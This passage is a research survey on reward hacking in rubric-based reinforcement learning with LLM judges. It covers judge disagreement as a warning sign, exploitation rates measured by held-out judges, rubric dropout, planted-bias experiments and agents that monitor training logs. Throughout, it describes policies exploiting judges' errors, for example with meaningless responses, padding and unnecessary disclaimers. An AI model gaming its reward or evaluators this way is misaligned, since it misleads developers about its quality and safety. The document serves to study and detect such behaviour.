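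In another experiment, the policy was the only judge, and the researchers included the correct answer in the judge's instructions for a small share of the problems. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. In safety training, a developer could supply expert labels for some responses instead.

### Does disagreement warn of reward hacking?

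Penalising disagreement reduced reward hacking in the 2023 experiments by Coste and colleagues, which suggests that a rise in disagreement could serve as a warning. The argument for using it has four premises:

1. A policy hacks the reward by exploiting the judges' errors.
2. Judges have different weaknesses, so an exploit fools only some of them.
3. Disagreement therefore rises as the exploit spreads.
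4. Little else would make disagreement rise.

A model can hack the reward even when every judge applies the rubric correctly, if the rubric leaves out something important. There is then no reason to expect the judges' scores to differ.

Judges have different weaknesses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges of mathematical answers on 14 kinds of meaningless response. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from did so on 13%. A third judge accepted each kind of response on at most 0.4% of problems. A panel of these three would often disagree about the brace, but judges' weaknesses can also overlap, as they did in Rentschler and Roberts's panel.

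Whether an exploit increases disagreement depends on how many judges it fools. Suppose three judges would otherwise give a response the same score, and an exploit adds 3 points to the score of each judge it fools. The scores then differ by 3 points if it fools one or two judges, but stay equal if it fools all three.

| Judges fooled | Added to the mean | Added disagreement | Added to the mean minus half the disagreement | Added to the minimum |
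|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Disagreement among the three judges reveals exploits that work on one or two of them, but not exploits that work on all three, which earn the largest reward.

Disagreement can rise for many other reasons. For example, a policy may replace plain refusals with detailed answers, which are harder to judge, or a provider may update one of the judges. Afrin and Shihab discuss an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their errors. In the same experiment, choosing examples for labelling by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

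A rise in disagreement among the judges is therefore a reason to read some responses, but steady or falling disagreement is not evidence that the reward is sound.

Penalising disagreement also changes which exploits are rewarded. When the reward is the mean score, an exploit that fools all the judges gets three times as much reward as one that fools a single judge. With the penalty, the single-judge exploit gets nothing and the shared exploit still gets its full 3 points. A genuine improvement that only two judges recognise gets 1 point instead of 2, so it competes less well with the shared exploit. Dropping disputed responses, as RaRE does, has a similar effect. These rules can still be worth using because they block exploits that fool only some judges, but they leave in place the exploits that the panel cannot detect.

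### Measuring exploitation with held-out judges

Mahmoud and colleagues followed this process with judges that had no part in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. A single judge supplied the reward in each run, either the cheap, less accurate GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results with the same rubrics.

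Every 25 training steps, the researchers compared the verdicts on responses to 300 test prompts in each field. They called a criterion newly credited if the training judge accepted it at this checkpoint but had rejected it at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by rubric weight, that all three held-out judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

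Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if the held-out judges unanimously reject it and 0 otherwise.

| Field and training judge | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
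| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The first column is a share of all criteria, measured against the held-out panel's majority, while the second is a share of new credits only. Still, the contrast shows that testing a judge on ordinary responses can reveal little about the errors that training will reinforce. A judge that wrongly credited one criterion in ten before training gave new credits that were mostly wrong by the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started at about 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

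The rate has two weaknesses as a measure of hacking. First, a judge that changes its verdict at random also produces new credits, and these make up a growing share when the policy stops improving, so the rate could rise even if the policy had found no new exploits. Second, the held-out panel can be wrong. In a separate comparison, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may have been correct.

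Other evidence supports the conclusion about the weak judge. In the medical run with that judge, the held-out panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain, falling to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

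The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge accepted something the response merely implied. In the remaining 29%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. If the two formed a panel, they would therefore probably share some of these errors.

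They also tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. The policy wrote responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measured how much less probability it assigned to the same responses without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In the four main runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the held-out panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. But because it uses the rubric as its standard, it cannot show that the rubric is incomplete.

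### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

That was the remaining problem in the medical run with the strong judge. The three held-out judges preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
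| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and only 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. The trained model wrote responses almost three times as long, with more correct claims and more incorrect ones. It met 60% of the safety-disclaimer criteria, up from 26%, but its safety rating fell slightly, so the added disclaimers apparently did not make the advice safer.

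To expose this, the developer had to ask the judges a different question. A larger panel using the same rubric would not have helped, because the judges mostly agreed that the trained model met more criteria. The pattern was weaker on HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to things a response should avoid. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points on those rubrics instead of 1.02, and the safety rating barely changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because the ratings came from models, not people, and the researchers trained each configuration only once.

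### The gap between two judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a simpler warning sign, the gap between the training judge's score and a held-out judge's. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's responses on benchmarks outside the training data. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per word, so using it to grade every training response would have been expensive.

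On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's held-out score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the held-out score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The direction in which the gap changes is more informative than its size, which may only reflect one judge being stricter. A constant difference in severity shifts one curve up or down, but it cannot make one rise while the other falls. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out judge's errors may instead have changed as the policy's style changed, so it might have given lower scores to responses that were still improving. However, they observed that the late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. On science questions, every late response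 ran to the length limit.

A peak can also be misleading because it is the highest of many noisy scores. The researchers had about 30 checkpoints over 600 steps. If each held-out score had a standard error of 1 point, the best score would be overstated by at most 2.6 points on average, according to Afrin and Shihab's bound. Chance could therefore explain part of the small medical decline, but the decline in science is much too large to be explained this way.

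Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each step. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. An exploit that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half of the criteria hardly changed the peak held-out scores, but it raised the average over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

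Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the held-out score fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. An exploit that satisfies most of the criteria earns a reward whichever ones remain. Dropout also leaves the proportions between responses' expected advantages unchanged before division by the standard deviation, so it works mainly by making narrow exploits a less reliable source of reward. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most did worse than no intervention, with a held-out medical score of 27.0%.

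A developer could try the same idea with a panel by scoring each group of responses with a random subset of the judges. This might weaken exploits that fool one judge, but it would not affect an exploit that fools all of them.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking begins or which error causes it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which both are much easier to determine. Its reward combines the score of a clean judge with a bonus from a judge that has a planted bias:

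$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the response contains the planted feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. Both judges were versions of the same prompted model, Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B. The "clean" score excludes the planted bonus but may still reflect any other biases in the judge model.

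The researchers tracked the average difference between the full reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring responses that had the feature. They counted hacking as starting at the first training step where both measures passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

| Task | Planted preference | Start of hacking | Odds ratio before hacking |
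|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Blessings | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical advice | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in successful responses. The policy tended to exploit a bias sooner when the feature was already associated with success, probably because training reinforced both together. In two other settings, the policy did not exploit the bias during the experiment.

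If this pattern extends to safety, a policy could learn early to add unnecessary warnings, because careful responses often contain warnings. A developer would have trouble noticing this, since the reward would rise as responses became more careful and, at the same time, as unnecessary warnings increased.

The damage was sometimes large. Training with the clean judge alone raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

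CHERRL shows that disagreement between judges works as a warning under ideal conditions. Only one judge has the planted bias, so the difference between the clean score and the full reward grows exactly as the feature spreads. If both judges had the same bias, the difference would stay at zero.

Wang and colleagues also tested an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs without seeing the clean score. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the exploit and searches for the step at which it began. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six. Every run contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure false alarms.

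### Which errors the policy finds first

A judge's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of which of its errors a policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues argue that this is because a policy can learn an exploit only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the product of these two frequencies exposure. To test this explanation, they first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to produce 14 meaningless patterns at different rates, then trained it with GRPO against each judge.

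The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. One judge was more accurate than another on ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in three of three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the less accurate judge. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where few honest answers earned a reward, so an accepted exploit received a large advantage. The patterns had to be planted because the same policy without them did not exploit a judge within 300 steps.

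Exposure at the start did not predict what happened later. In six runs, including some in follow-up experiments, a second exploit spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, it no longer gives a response an advantage over the others, so only something with a higher acceptance rate can gain.

If panels behave in the same way, a policy might first learn a common exploit that fools one judge and later replace it with a rarer one that fools them all. Disagreement would rise and then fall, and a developer might mistake the fall for a recovery.

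The step at which hacking starts is also hard to predict. *SimHack* (2026) treats it as a probability distribution because it can differ between repeated runs with identical settings. The paper also reports that it depends on several parts of the training setup, not only on the initial policy.

### Why the components need re-estimating

Variance components depend on the responses that the judges score, and training changes those responses. If a developer estimates the components only once, before training, the estimates describe the original policy rather than the trained one. The judges' accuracy can change too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges lose much of their accuracy, measured against human labels, on outputs that a search has selected.

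In the running example, suppose an exploit adds 3 points to the scores from judges A and C but not judge B, and appears in a share $s$ of a large set of responses, independently of everything else. By the earlier method, the exploit adds $3s(1-s)$ to both the variance between responses and the interaction variance, and $3s^2$ to the severity variance.

| Responses with the exploit | Added to response variance | Added to interaction | Added to severity | Relative coefficient, three judges | The same, if the exploit fools all three |
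|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.43 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The reliability coefficient barely changes when the exploit works on two judges and rises when it works on all three, so the developer would not notice the exploit from the coefficient in either case.

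While only some responses contain the exploit, it appears as an interaction between judge and response. Once every response contains it, it appears as a change in severity, with judges A and C looking 3 points more lenient than before. A developer who estimates severity from the current responses and subtracts it would also remove the disagreement that revealed the exploit.

It is therefore better to estimate severity from a fixed set of reference responses. At each checkpoint, the judges can score these along with the policy's new responses to a fixed set of prompts. If the scores of the reference responses change, a judge has changed. If only the judges' relative strictness on the new responses changes, the policy's responses have probably gained a feature that affects some judges' scores more than others'. Scoring a small part of both sets repeatedly would show whether the judges' noise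 has changed too.

Only an outside check on new responses can reveal an exploit that fools every judge equally. If the developer chooses a checkpoint for its high score on that check, people should also review a fresh sample of its responses before the developer relies on it.

Some signals of reward hacking come from the training process itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the gradient, which determines the size of the policy's updates, grew when the policy began to hack a judge of mathematical answers. The paper also warns that some exploits may not produce a larger gradient. Like disagreement among judges, the gradient's size is more useful for deciding when to inspect responses than for certifying that they are safe.

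The table below combines the reward, disagreement and an outside check. Unless otherwise stated, its entries apply when the developer measures disagreement after subtracting severity estimated from the reference responses.

| Combined reward | Disagreement | Outside check | Likely explanation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady or falls | Rises | The responses are becoming safer. | The outside check shares the panel's errors. |
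| Rises | Rises | Rises | The responses are improving but are harder to judge. | An exploit that fools some judges is spreading alongside real improvement, or a provider has changed a judge. |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | An exploit fools some of the judges. | The policy has adopted a new style, and the judges and the check apply different standards to it. |
| Rises | Steady or falls | Falls | An exploit fools the whole panel, or the rubric leaves out something important. | The check's errors have changed with the policy, or it measures something else, such as helpfulness. |
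| Rises | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | An exploit that fools every judge has replaced one that fooled some. | The developer has subtracted the first exploit as severity, or the scores have reached the top of the scale. |
| Rises | Steady | Steady | The policy is learning features that the judges like but that do not affect safety. | The responses are safer, but the check is too noisy or too coarse to detect it. |
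| Steady | Falls | Steady | The responses have become more alike, for example because the policy refuses more often. | The judges have become less noisy after a provider's update. |
| Steady | Rises | Falls | The policy is drifting towards responses that the panel judges poorly. | A judge has changed, and the decline in the check is sampling error. |
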